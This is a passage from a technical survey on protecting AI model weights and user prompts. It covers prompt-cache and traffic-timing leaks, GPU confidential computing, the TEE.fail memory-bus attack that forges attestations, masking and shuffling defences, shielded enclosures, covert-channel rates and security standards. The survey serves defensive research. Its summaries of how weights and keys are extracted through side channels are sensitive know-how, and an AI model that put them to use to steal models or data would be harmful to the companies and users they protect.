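In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) still found shared caches for 12 of 28 model listings on OpenRouter, which carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. Through one relay, they also recovered a sequence of eight words that they had sent from a second account. The attacker had only four candidates for each word, so there were 65,536 possible sequences, and the experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same method would need about 98,000 requests, and the entries would have to stay in the cache throughout. They found no commercial service from which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

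### Hiding the traffic pattern

A service could hide packet sizes and timing almost completely by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this would slow down answers and use much more bandwidth. Providers have chosen measures with less overhead. The table gives the *Whisper Leak* scores with each measure in place.

| Defence | Providers | Cost | Remaining score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
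| Padding of random length | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft | Some extra traffic | GPT-4o mini on Azure: 92.9, down from 97.5 |
| Grouping tokens | Google, Anthropic, Alibaba | Text appears in larger jumps | Gemini: 82 to 84; Claude 3 Haiku: 91; Qwen2.5: 99 |
| Dummy packets | None named | Two to three times the traffic | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI: 93.3, down from 98.1 |

OpenAI and Microsoft introduced padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. Mistral and xAI also deployed fixes, while some other providers declined to. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably for reasons unrelated to security. In simulations, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but the attack's score against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or believe padding probably makes the attack impractical with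 current methods. However, the attack still scored a high 92.9 per cent with padding, and they were partly judging their own employer's fix.

How much traffic reveals after padding depends on how the model generates text. Zhang and colleagues tested their topic classifier without any information about packet sizes, as if padding had hidden them perfectly. The classifier then did no better than guessing for GPT-4o, but for DeepSeek, which generates several tokens at once when the text is predictable, it still identified the right disease in about 73 per cent of cases and the right type of clause in 54 per cent from timing alone. Real padding of random length hides sizes less thoroughly than in this test, because long answers still produce more data in total.

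A provider's padding also protects only the provider's own connection. If a health company builds a chatbot on a padded service, its server receives the padded answer, removes the filler and may stream the text to the patient one token at a time. In a simulation of this arrangement, the classifier identified the topic in about 90 per cent of cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use both padding and grouping all the way to the user in their own chatbots, the one deployment that Zhang and colleagues didn't attack. Companies that build their own chatbots can do the same, but common chatbot software doesn't support it, so they would have to change how the software sends text.

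### Separating the caches

Giving each customer a separate cache prevents strangers from testing guesses. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace (a subdivision of an organisation) and DeepSeek by user. Colleagues who share a cache may still be able to learn about one another's prompts. Anthropic allows each organisation at most 100 workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers can't give each customer a separate workspace.

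Researchers disagree about how much giving each customer a separate cache slows a service. Gu and colleagues expected the effect to be small, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. But in tests reported in *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separate caches made the typical wait for the first token about 45 per cent longer on a model with 14 billion weights. The difference is probably due to how people use the models. Coding assistants and other agents put thousands of tokens of standard instructions before the user's request, and without sharing, the service has to process these again for each customer.

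The standard instructions are often public, so customers can share that part safely. Sun and colleagues simulated this approach using real conversations and the instructions of five public agents. Complete separation increased the work of processing prompts to 2.3 to 3.1 times the original, while separating only the text after the public instructions increased it by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. The operator has to mark correctly where the public instructions end, because any private text included in the shared part would leak.

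Other systems share cached passages between customers by default and stop when something looks suspicious. CacheSolidarity, for example, stops sharing a passage once its use by several customers looks like an attack. Pennas and colleagues measured waits up to 30 per cent shorter with this system than when customers' caches were kept completely separate.

Delays can hide the cache without separating it. An attacker who finds a way to repeat the measurement can average out small random delays. Mirage instead delays a cached answer by as much time as an uncached one would typically have taken. The customer loses the faster response, but the provider still saves the computation. To avoid slowing ordinary users, Mirage does this only after someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text. This reduced the success of three known attacks to nearly that of guessing. Mirage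 deliberately does not delay answers to the first few guesses, so it offers less protection to a secret with only a few possible values, such as which of three companies a client plans to buy.

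## Confidential computing and attacks on the memory bus

Separating customers doesn't protect a model from the operator of the server. An AI company that rents a server has to load its model's weights into the server's memory, and the operator controls the building and the software that starts the company's programs. Without further protection, the operator's staff can copy the weights. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by having the company trust the makers of the chips instead of the operator. It defends well against software attacks by the operator, but in October 2025 researchers defeated it with a cheap device attached to a server's memory.

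### Copying a model on its way to the GPU

A server's processor sends data to its GPU over a PCIe link, a standard connection for plug-in hardware. When a service starts, the model's weights cross this link into the GPU's memory and stay there. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues presented the Hermes attack, which rebuilt neural networks from the unencrypted traffic on the link with no loss of accuracy. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the attack as needing no software on the victim's machine and leaving nothing in its logs.

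Hermes avoids the difficulties of correlation power analysis because the weights cross the link as ordinary numbers, so the observer only has to work out where each number belongs. The packets include memory addresses, and AI software usually stores each layer's weights in one continuous block of memory and sends the layers in the order the model uses them.

Jain and colleagues simulated the attack in software, without tapping a real link, and recovered a small two-category classifier exactly. When they shuffled the layers before sending them, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

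### From a protected virtual machine to a released key

Cloud customers usually work in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. A program called the hypervisor manages these machines and can normally read their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that create confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts a confidential machine's main memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

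Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the system works from Nvidia's patents, its published code and experiments on an H100, a Hopper GPU. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. The GPU starts only firmware (its built-in software) that carries Nvidia's signature.
2. Nvidia's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. The two derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
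3. The GPU closes most of its memory and controls to the rest of the server.
4. The GPU and the processor each produce a signed report on their state.
5. If the reports pass inspection, the AI company sends the virtual machine the key to its encrypted weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and leaves them in a part of main memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them in its own protected memory.

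The signed report, called an attestation, describes the chip's identity and protected state. Nvidia builds a unique secret key into every GPU. The GPU combines this key with a fingerprint of its firmware to produce a signing key, which it uses to sign 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The checking software follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia, checks with Nvidia whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values.

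Everything the company wants to protect depends on attestation. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, describes releasing model decryption keys only after attestation. A customer can demand the same evidence before sending a confidential prompt.

The shared part of main memory in the last step is called a staging buffer or bounce buffer. The operator can read it but finds only ciphertext. Both sides also keep a counter that changes the encryption for every message, so sending the same data twice produces two different ciphertexts. In the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) call repeated ciphertext "unacceptable" because it could give an attacker knowledge of the system and its data. The counter also stops an attacker from resending a recorded message.

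### What remains closed

Nvidia has published design overviews and the code for some drivers, but not the GPU's firmware or the main parts of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore had to study much of the system from outside. They identified six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found that the contents of commands and transfers were generally encrypted but some of the accompanying information wasn't.

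An operator can read the headers of messages to the GPU's control processor and see when the driver sends a command. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing roughly indicates their size. An operator might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the headers. None of this revealed a weight or a prompt. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and disguising the timing.

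The team could say least about the most important path, the transfers made by CUDA, which carry the weights, the prompts and the program code. They could see CUDA collect encryption keys but couldn't follow what it did with the data. Asad and Grunseid (2026) later filled part of this gap in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a B200, a GPU from the newer Blackwell generation. They moved 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the processor and recorded 8.44 gibibytes passing through the decryption software. This is good evidence that large transfers are encrypted, but it doesn't cover the smaller items that CUDA sends, such as the settings for each calculation.

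The GPU's control registers, which hold settings and status information, are another gap. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions through which the operator might reach them. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia hasn't documented what most of those positions are for.

Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. This removes some convenient side channels. But the GPU still draws power and emits radio waves, and the model's answers still travel over the network in packets of varying size.

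The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. The manufacturers have to fix many of these flaws with updates. An attacker who gets into the virtual machine can take the model's weights before they reach the GPU.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Published descriptions of these systems contradict one another. Jain and colleagues write that confidential computing encrypts the links between GPUs on Hopper and Blackwell, while Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory. Nvidia's documents settle the question about the links and most of the question about memory.

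| Part of the system | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted, but closed to outsiders | Closed to outsiders, probably not encrypted |

When several GPUs run a large model together, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink. When Nvidia released its eight-GPU mode for Hopper, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Jain and colleagues are therefore wrong about this mode, though they are right about Blackwell. Someone who managed to tap the links in such a Hopper server could read intermediate results calculated from customers' prompts.

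GPU memory is different because the GPU computes directly on its contents. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be readable there while the GPU works on them. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections, with a high risk of destroying it. Asad and Grunseid's statement doesn't outweigh this explanation, because they measured speed and assumed the security.

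The white paper is unclear about whether Blackwell keeps data encrypted in GPU memory. It describes both generations as decrypting data when it enters protected GPU memory, which suggests that the data then stays readable. But it also mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". A company that needs encrypted GPU memory should ask Nvidia whether Blackwell provides it.

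### Scattering the weights

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make a stolen copy of GPU memory useless. AI software normally stores a model in long continuous stretches of memory, but CloakLM divides it into two-megabyte pages and scatters them. The software keeps a list of the pages' locations, so the model runs as usual. A thief who copies the memory without this list gets all the weights, but in the wrong order.

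The researchers tested this with an attack that tries different arrangements until the model gives a known correct answer. With ordinary software, the attack reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time. Scattering took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and didn't measurably slow the model afterwards unless the software repeated it very often.

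CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic. This increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, a delay that would do little to stop a thief.

The evidence for scattering is stronger, but the attack tested was crude. It ignored the weights themselves, which could help an attacker put the pages in order. For example, if the victim had fine-tuned a public model, many pages might still closely resemble pages of the original. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft more expensive. They also assume that the server's software is trustworthy, because anyone who can read the list of pages can undo the scattering. CloakLM therefore supplements confidential computing rather than replacing it, although the team didn't test the two together.

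### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Main memory is easier to reach than GPU memory because it consists of separate modules, and its connections to the processor, called the memory bus, run across the server's circuit board. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the encrypted data on this bus in recent Intel and AMD servers. The name refers to trusted execution environments (TEEs), a general term for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines.

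The weakness is that the encryption doesn't change over time. In simplified form, the ciphertext is

c = E(k, a, v)

where k is the secret key, a is the address in memory and v is the value stored there. If the same value returns to the same address, the same ciphertext appears on the bus.

Suppose a memory cell can only hold 0 or 1, and a program writes to it five times. The letters and digits in the table stand for ciphertexts.

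| Write | Value | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | K7 | K7 |
| 2 | 1 | P2 | R9 |
| 3 | 0 | K7 | D4 |
| 4 | 0 | K7 | M1 |
| 5 | 1 | P2 | X6 |

Without a counter, the observer sees K7, P2, K7, K7, P2. The values must be either 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. If the observer knows that this program always starts by writing 0, then K7 means 0 and P2 means 1, and the observer can read every later value in the cell without breaking the cipher or learning the key. With a counter, like the one Nvidia uses for traffic to the GPU, the observer learns only that the program wrote to the cell five times.

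A real block of memory can hold far too many values for a complete dictionary, and each address needs its own dictionary. But programs often choose from a small, predictable set of values. Digital signature software, for example, may split a secret number into short pieces and use each piece to select an entry from a table. If a piece has four bits, the table has only 16 entries. An observer who has matched the entries to their ciphertexts can see which one the program selects, learn the secret number piece by piece, and use it to calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation.

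Intel used stronger memory encryption in an earlier design for personal computers, but that design supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Servers needed up to a terabyte, and Intel gave up some of the protection to support that much. Chuang and colleagues consider it an open research problem to provide the stronger protection for that amount of memory.

### A genuine signature on a false report

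A stolen attestation key is more useful to an attacker than the contents of any one virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from an Intel machine that had all its security updates and was rated fully trusted by Intel's system. The key let them sign reports for confidential virtual machines that didn't exist, and those reports passed verification.

The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, together with a forged Intel report. They could then run programs on a GPU without any protection while the checks showed a confidential system. They didn't extract a key from an Nvidia GPU or break its encryption. One of their demonstrations involved a language model service.

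This undermines the way an AI company releases the decryption key for its weights. The company's key server would accept the validly signed reports as proof that the weights were going to a protected machine, and would send the key to an operator who can read everything. The attacker wouldn't need to recover weights one at a time from the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues didn't steal a commercial model this way, but the procedure doesn't depend on the model's size.

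The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control over its operating system. The server's operator has both, and confidential computing is supposed to protect users from operators. A co-tenant has neither, and a burglar would have only physical access.

AMD's processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine, though the attestations they forged were for Intel's system.

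According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), two earlier attacks used devices on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, from the same group as the TEE.fail attack, passively read ciphertext and built a dictionary matching it to the unencrypted values. Battering RAM, from a separate team, also attacked SGX, Intel's protection for individual programs, on the same generation of server processors. The TEE.fail attack extended the approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

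### Outside the promise

Intel responded that TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies published their responses on 28 October 2025, after hearing from the researchers.

The position is consistent with the companies' technical documents, and there is a reasonable case for it. No chip can withstand an attacker with unlimited time and equipment, so a manufacturer has to choose which attacks to defend against. In a large data centre, guards and access controls also make it harder to tamper with a server unnoticed. Confidential computing still protects a customer there from a dishonest administrator who works remotely, or from a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor.

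But customers can easily think it protects them from more than this. One goal in Nvidia's white paper is to ensure that devices on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". Nvidia promises protection from "basic physical attacks" but not from "sophisticated" ones, and doesn't clearly define the difference. It's hard to call a device sophisticated when hobbyists can afford it. Nvidia also leaves the encryption of main memory to Intel and AMD, so its goal depends on two companies that don't promise to meet it.

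Vendors go further in their sales material. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes models, training data and prompts as "isolated across the entire AI lifecycle". Supermicro, a server maker, assures businesses in *Secure AI* that they can "confidently deploy" AI in public clouds. In a June 2026 paper from the company Confidential.ai, published eight months after TEE.fail, Asad and Grunseid list people with physical access among those who could read an unprotected model, then say that confidential computing "closes this gap".

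An AI company should therefore treat attestation as evidence about a machine's hardware and software, and find out separately who has physical access to it. Some cryptocurrency projects let anyone join with a server that passes attestation, and TEE.fail removes their main reason to trust a stranger's machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, several such projects are starting to check that servers are in secure data centres, or to accept only particular processors whose location they know. These measures again require some trust in the operator. Guarded and shielded buildings can reduce the remaining risk, but the customer has to rely on someone else to guard them.

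### What confidential inference costs

Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which confidential computing slowed AI systems by about 10 to 20 per cent. Figures from 2026 are lower for well-configured systems but vary widely with the software and the task.

| Task | Slowdown (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one B200, standard software | 34 to 39 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one B200, modified software | Typically about 1, at worst 6.5 | Asad and Grunseid |
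| Inference on four B200s, long answers | 1.5 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight B200s, long answers | About 3 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight B200s, short answers | 14 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | Mostly 10 to 13, at worst 24 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on B300s | 1.0 to 7.5 | Nvidia |

The GPU's calculations themselves are hardly any slower. One cost comes from the encrypted channel for commands, which adds about 12 microseconds every time the processor gives the GPU a new piece of work:

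extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step, in which the model produces one token for every answer it is working on. At 12 extra microseconds per command, this added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5 milliseconds. Speed fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Bundling the commands avoids most of this slowdown. In a simplified test program, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the commands were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled.

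The standard software also lost time because the GPU had to wait while the CPU collected each new token. Collecting tokens in the background removed most of this delay, although Asad and Grunseid tested that change on a different model.

Encrypting NVLink is the other main source of overhead, and better software can't remove it. The encryption slowed transfers between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent. It affects inference most when the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs then exchange a lot of data at once. Prompt processing is a small part of the total time for a long answer, so the slowdown on eight GPUs was 14 per cent for 256-token answers and about 3 per cent for 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the traffic and kept 94 per cent of the speed.

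In Nvidia's 14 tests, protection reduced performance by just under 4 per cent on average. Nvidia advertises up to 98 per cent of the performance of an unprotected system, a figure that only two of the tests reached. Both sets of measurements come from companies with an interest in selling confidential computing, but they compare the same hardware with protection on and off, and they broadly agree. For most companies, protecting a valuable model is worth a loss of a few per cent, provided that their engineers adapt the software.

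### Hardware since TEE.fail

Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Fixing this would require new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time, without slowing access to a terabyte of memory.

The most visible change so far is that Linux gained initial support in February 2026 for encrypting the PCIe link itself, which connects the GPU to the processor. With suitable processors and GPUs, this could eventually let a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, without a staging buffer. Transfers would be faster, and the operator would no longer see the headers that Gu and colleagues found in that buffer. Asad and Grunseid reported in June that their Blackwell system didn't support this yet. Encrypting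 the PCIe link wouldn't stop TEE.fail, because that attack reads the connection between the processor and main memory.

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors. A company could run a much larger model in one protected area, without relying on an Intel or AMD processor. Chuang and colleagues tested only Intel and AMD machines, so whether Vera's main memory has the same weakness is an open question.

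## Defences in chips, software and buildings

Confidential computing doesn't stop a chip from giving off signals, because the GPU still has to calculate with unencrypted weights. Defenders can make the signal independent of the secret, vary the order of the chip's work, add noise, or keep observers too far away to measure anything useful. The choice depends on what the defender controls. The maker of a smart camera can't keep observers away from it, because anyone can buy one. An AI laboratory can guard its data centre, but it can't change the design of most of the chips it uses.

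### Splitting a weight into random shares

Masking is the standard defence for ciphers. The chip splits each secret into two or more shares, each random on its own, and computes with the shares instead of the secret.

Suppose a weight is 5 and the chip calculates modulo 16, which means that numbers wrap around to 0 after 15. For each run, the chip draws a random number r as one share and uses 5 − r as the other. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, it multiplies each share by 3:

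| Run | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 1 × 3 | Share 2 × 3 | Sum of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The products always add up to 15, the correct answer, but the chip keeps them separate because their sum would reveal the weight. Over many runs, each share takes every value from 0 to 15 equally often, whatever the weight is, so correlation power analysis on a single share reveals nothing about the weight. An observer can still combine measurements of both shares from the same trace, but this compounds the noise and usually takes far more traces.

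Masking is expensive for neural networks. After the first layer, the inputs are secret too, because the chip calculated them from the weights. The chip then has to multiply two split numbers, which takes four multiplications instead of one:

(a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd

Masking needs fresh random numbers for every run. At one byte per weight, a model with a billion weights would need a gigabyte of them each time, while an AES-128 key has only 16 bytes to mask.

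Activation functions cause a different problem. A common one turns negative values into zero, so it depends on the sign of the total, which neither share reveals. If the total is −2 and the shares are 7 and −9, applying the function to each share gives 7 + 0 = 7, but the right answer is 0. The chip needs special circuits that find the sign without combining the shares. According to Kurian, Dubey and colleagues in *No TPU Left Behind*, this makes masking hard to deploy on general-purpose accelerators. Floating-point numbers make masking harder still because they don't wrap around, so a share can't be uniformly random.

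Another way to make the signal independent of the data is to give every wire a partner that carries the opposite value, so that about the same number of transistors switch for a 0 as for a 1. This takes roughly twice the circuitry, and only a chip designer can add it.

Homomorphic encryption would go further by letting a chip calculate with encrypted numbers. The chip would never hold a readable weight, so its emissions couldn't reveal one. But in a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic judged that such methods weren't yet mature enough to run AI models at the required scale and speed.

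### Shuffling and dummy work

Correlation power analysis compares the same moment in thousands of traces, so a chip can disrupt it by varying what it does at that moment. If a chip multiplies the nine weights of a filter in a new random order each time, only one trace in nine contains the weight the observer wants at any given moment, which reduces the correlation to about a ninth. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that reduction, so the attack needs about 81 times as many.

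An observer who adds up the measurements from all nine moments does better, needing only about nine times as many traces, because the sum always includes the right moment. But shuffling also hides the running sum before each step, which the attacks on weights require.

Shuffling the order of multiplications works less well on GPUs and TPUs than on microcontrollers, because GPUs and TPUs run many multiplications at once, which leaves fewer possible orders. On any chip, shuffling within a layer does little to hide the model's architecture, because the layers must run in sequence, each using the results of the one before.

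A developer can hide some of a model's architecture with dummy work, either by adding layers that do nothing useful or by widening several layers to the same size. The more dummy work the developer adds, the slower the model runs, and a small model disguised as a large one takes as long to run as the large one. The dummy work also has to use the same parts of the chip as real work, or attackers can use methods like GATEBLEED to tell them apart.

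A chip can also vary its clock speed at random, so that the same step falls at a different moment in each trace. Observers can often undo this by realigning the traces. Kurian and colleagues had to realign their own traces because the operating system kept disturbing the timing.

### Several sets of weights for one model

All these defences need control over the chip's circuits or at least its instructions, so they can't be used on devices already on sale. Kurian and colleagues looked for a defence that changes only the model. They chose Google's Edge TPU, the chip on which they had reconstructed models in TPUXtract.

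One defence trains several versions of each layer. At every training step, the software picks one version of each layer at random and updates only those. The training also rewards differences between versions, which might otherwise end up with nearly the same weights. Any combination of versions then works about equally well, so a network with ten layers and two versions of each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms. The device picks one of these forms at random each time it runs the model.

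Picking one is awkward on an Edge TPU because the chip can't follow instructions of the form "if this, then that". The researchers used multiplication instead. With three versions X, Y and Z, the chip calculates

0 × X + 1 × Y + 0 × Z = Y

This doesn't work for convolutional layers, whose weights have to be fixed in advance. For these layers, the chip runs all the versions in random order and multiplies every result except one by zero. Every trace therefore includes the calculations for every version, so the protection comes from the shuffling and dummy work.

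| Model | Versions per layer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Running time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, two layers | 2 | +0.6 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Digit reader, two layers | 8 | −0.5 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Small image network | 2 | −0.5 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers protected | 3 | −0.3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

The models stayed accurate but became much slower. EfficientNet took 62 milliseconds per image instead of 19.5. Training the digit reader with eight versions took 30 times as long as usual, though a developer only has to do this once.

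### What a leak test measures

Kurian and colleagues measured the protection with a standard leak test. The tester records one set of traces while the model processes the same input again and again, and another while it processes random inputs. For each moment in the traces, they calculate

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

where μ is the average signal in each set, σ is its spread and N is the number of traces. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Chance alone produces such a value about seven times in a million.

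The value of t depends on the number of readings. For the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, the two averages differed by 5 and the readings scattered by about 10. With 2,000 readings in each group, t is about 16, a clear leak, but with 50 in each group it is only 2.5 and the same card passes. A pass therefore means only that the tester found no leak with that many readings.

For the digit reader with two versions, the highest t in the second layer fell from 312 to 101. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, an observer would need about (312/101)² ≈ 9.5 times as many traces to see the leak as clearly as before. In the first layer, the highest t fell only from 155 to 152.

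Kurian and colleagues also tried eight versions with a much stronger push to make them different. Most of the second layer scored below 4.5, with a peak slightly above that, but the first layer peaked at 42. This test used only 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the earlier one. With five times as many traces, a real leak that scored 4.4 would have scored about 10, so the defence looks better here partly because the test was weaker.

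Using more versions also has limited benefits. In the researchers' analysis, the highest t is at most

t₁ / √(((V − 1)/V) × k × d² + 1)

where t₁ is the value without the defence, V is the number of versions, d is the smallest distance between any two of them, and k depends on the hardware. Going from two versions to eight raises (V − 1)/V only from 0.5 to 0.875, which lowers the limit by at most a quarter. In practice, the closest versions also became more alike as their number grew. Making the versions more different is therefore more effective than adding more of them.

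A leak test shows that the signal depends on the data, but not that anyone can recover a secret from it. The first layer works directly on the input, so its signal differs between fixed and random inputs whatever the weights are, and its high score may reveal little about them. The noise-free signals in Qaiss and colleagues' simulation would fail any leak test, yet the attack on ResNet-18 didn't succeed.

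A low score doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the test compares only averages. Kurian and colleagues didn't try to recover any weights, with or without the defence. An attacker might first sort the traces by version and then analyse each group separately. Sorting could become easier as the versions become more different, and the attacker would need only one version of each layer, because the versions work in any combination. Until someone tries this, the results are evidence that the defence reduces the signal, but not that it protects the model.

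### Distance, steel and filters

A building can protect chips that have no defences of their own. A guarded area around the machines would defeat an attack like ModelSpy, at least with the antenna used in its main tests. Banning phones and other devices near the machines makes it harder to leave a recorder behind.

Metal shielding reduces the signal further. The most detailed recent calculations are in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. At 800 megahertz, a frequency at which some computer memory emits, a radio signal loses about seven-eighths of its power in every 0.007 millimetres of steel. A one-millimetre sheet is about 140 times that thick, so practically nothing gets through the metal itself.

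A shielded enclosure is weakest at its openings. Besides doors, AI racks need openings for thick power cables, optical fibres, water pipes and a lot of air, and MIRI suggests leading these through metal channels with at least two right-angled bends. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency (NSA) specification weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but MIRI warns that this would be hard to achieve with so many openings. Slowly changing magnetic fields also pass through metal. In one experiment MIRI cites, a program inside a shielded cage used them to send out 40 bits per second.

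Power cables can also carry signals out of the enclosure. A filter can pass the mains frequency and block higher ones, but commercial filters usually let through frequencies of up to several kilohertz. Filters also can't hide how much electricity a site uses, so an observer with access to the meter can estimate the scale of the workload.

Jamming masks the remaining emissions with random noise. MIRI would put the jammer inside the enclosure, where it can be powerful without disturbing radios outside. This may also avoid some of the legal problems of jamming, which MIRI does not discuss. Noise offers less protection against someone who can average many recordings of the same calculation. If the signal-to-noise ratio in amplitude is halved, they only need four times as many recordings.

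### How fast data could leave

MIRI's design deals mainly with covert channels. Information theory limits how fast they can carry data. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible rate as

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

where C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in power. The formula applies however clever the sender is.

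Suppose a power filter lets through a range of 10,000 hertz:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Limit for one cable (bits per second) | Limit for 64 cables (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66,600 | 4.3 million |
| 1 | 10,000 | 640,000 |
| 0.01 | 144 | 9,200 |

Weakening a strong signal a hundredfold, from 100 times the noise to the same level as the noise, reduces the rate at which information can leak only to about a seventh. Weakening it another hundredfold reduces the remaining rate to a seventieth. Weak shielding or jamming therefore achieves little, and most of the benefit comes once the signal is well below the noise.

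MIRI doesn't try to stop every bit. It considers a few kilobits per second acceptable because models are so large. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, sent at 5 kilobits per second, would take

70,000,000,000 × 8 / 5,000 = 112,000,000 seconds

or about three and a half years. At 4.3 million bits per second, the highest rate in the table, it would take a day and a half. Ordinary computer memory can also serve as a transmitter. In a 2020 experiment called BitJabber, a program sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall 15 centimetres thick. At that rate, the same model would take 65 days.

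These figures assume that something inside can read the stored weights and send them efficiently. A passive observer has no such help.

The limit of 5 kilobits per second protects only large secrets. At that rate, a 2,000-character description of an architecture (16,000 bits) would leak in about three seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key in a twentieth of a second. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a large model's full weights through a side channel, but warns that an attacker could instead take a key that decrypts them. In a separate study, RAND notes that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make models better or cheaper to train, are often compact enough to leak in many ways.

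MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and is based on three weeks of research rather than a working prototype. MIRI recommends building a prototype and letting specialists attack it before anyone relies on the design.

### What the standards ask for

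RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. It first addresses emissions at level 4, which covers the routine operations of leading state-sponsored groups. At this level, RAND asks companies to protect stored weights against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks" and to ban devices near the machines. Level 5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Here RAND also asks companies to add noise, time delays and a constant inference time, so that response times reveal nothing.

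The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these upper levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned level 5 into draft requirements. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years of time, a budget of up to $1 billion, and methods years ahead of published research.

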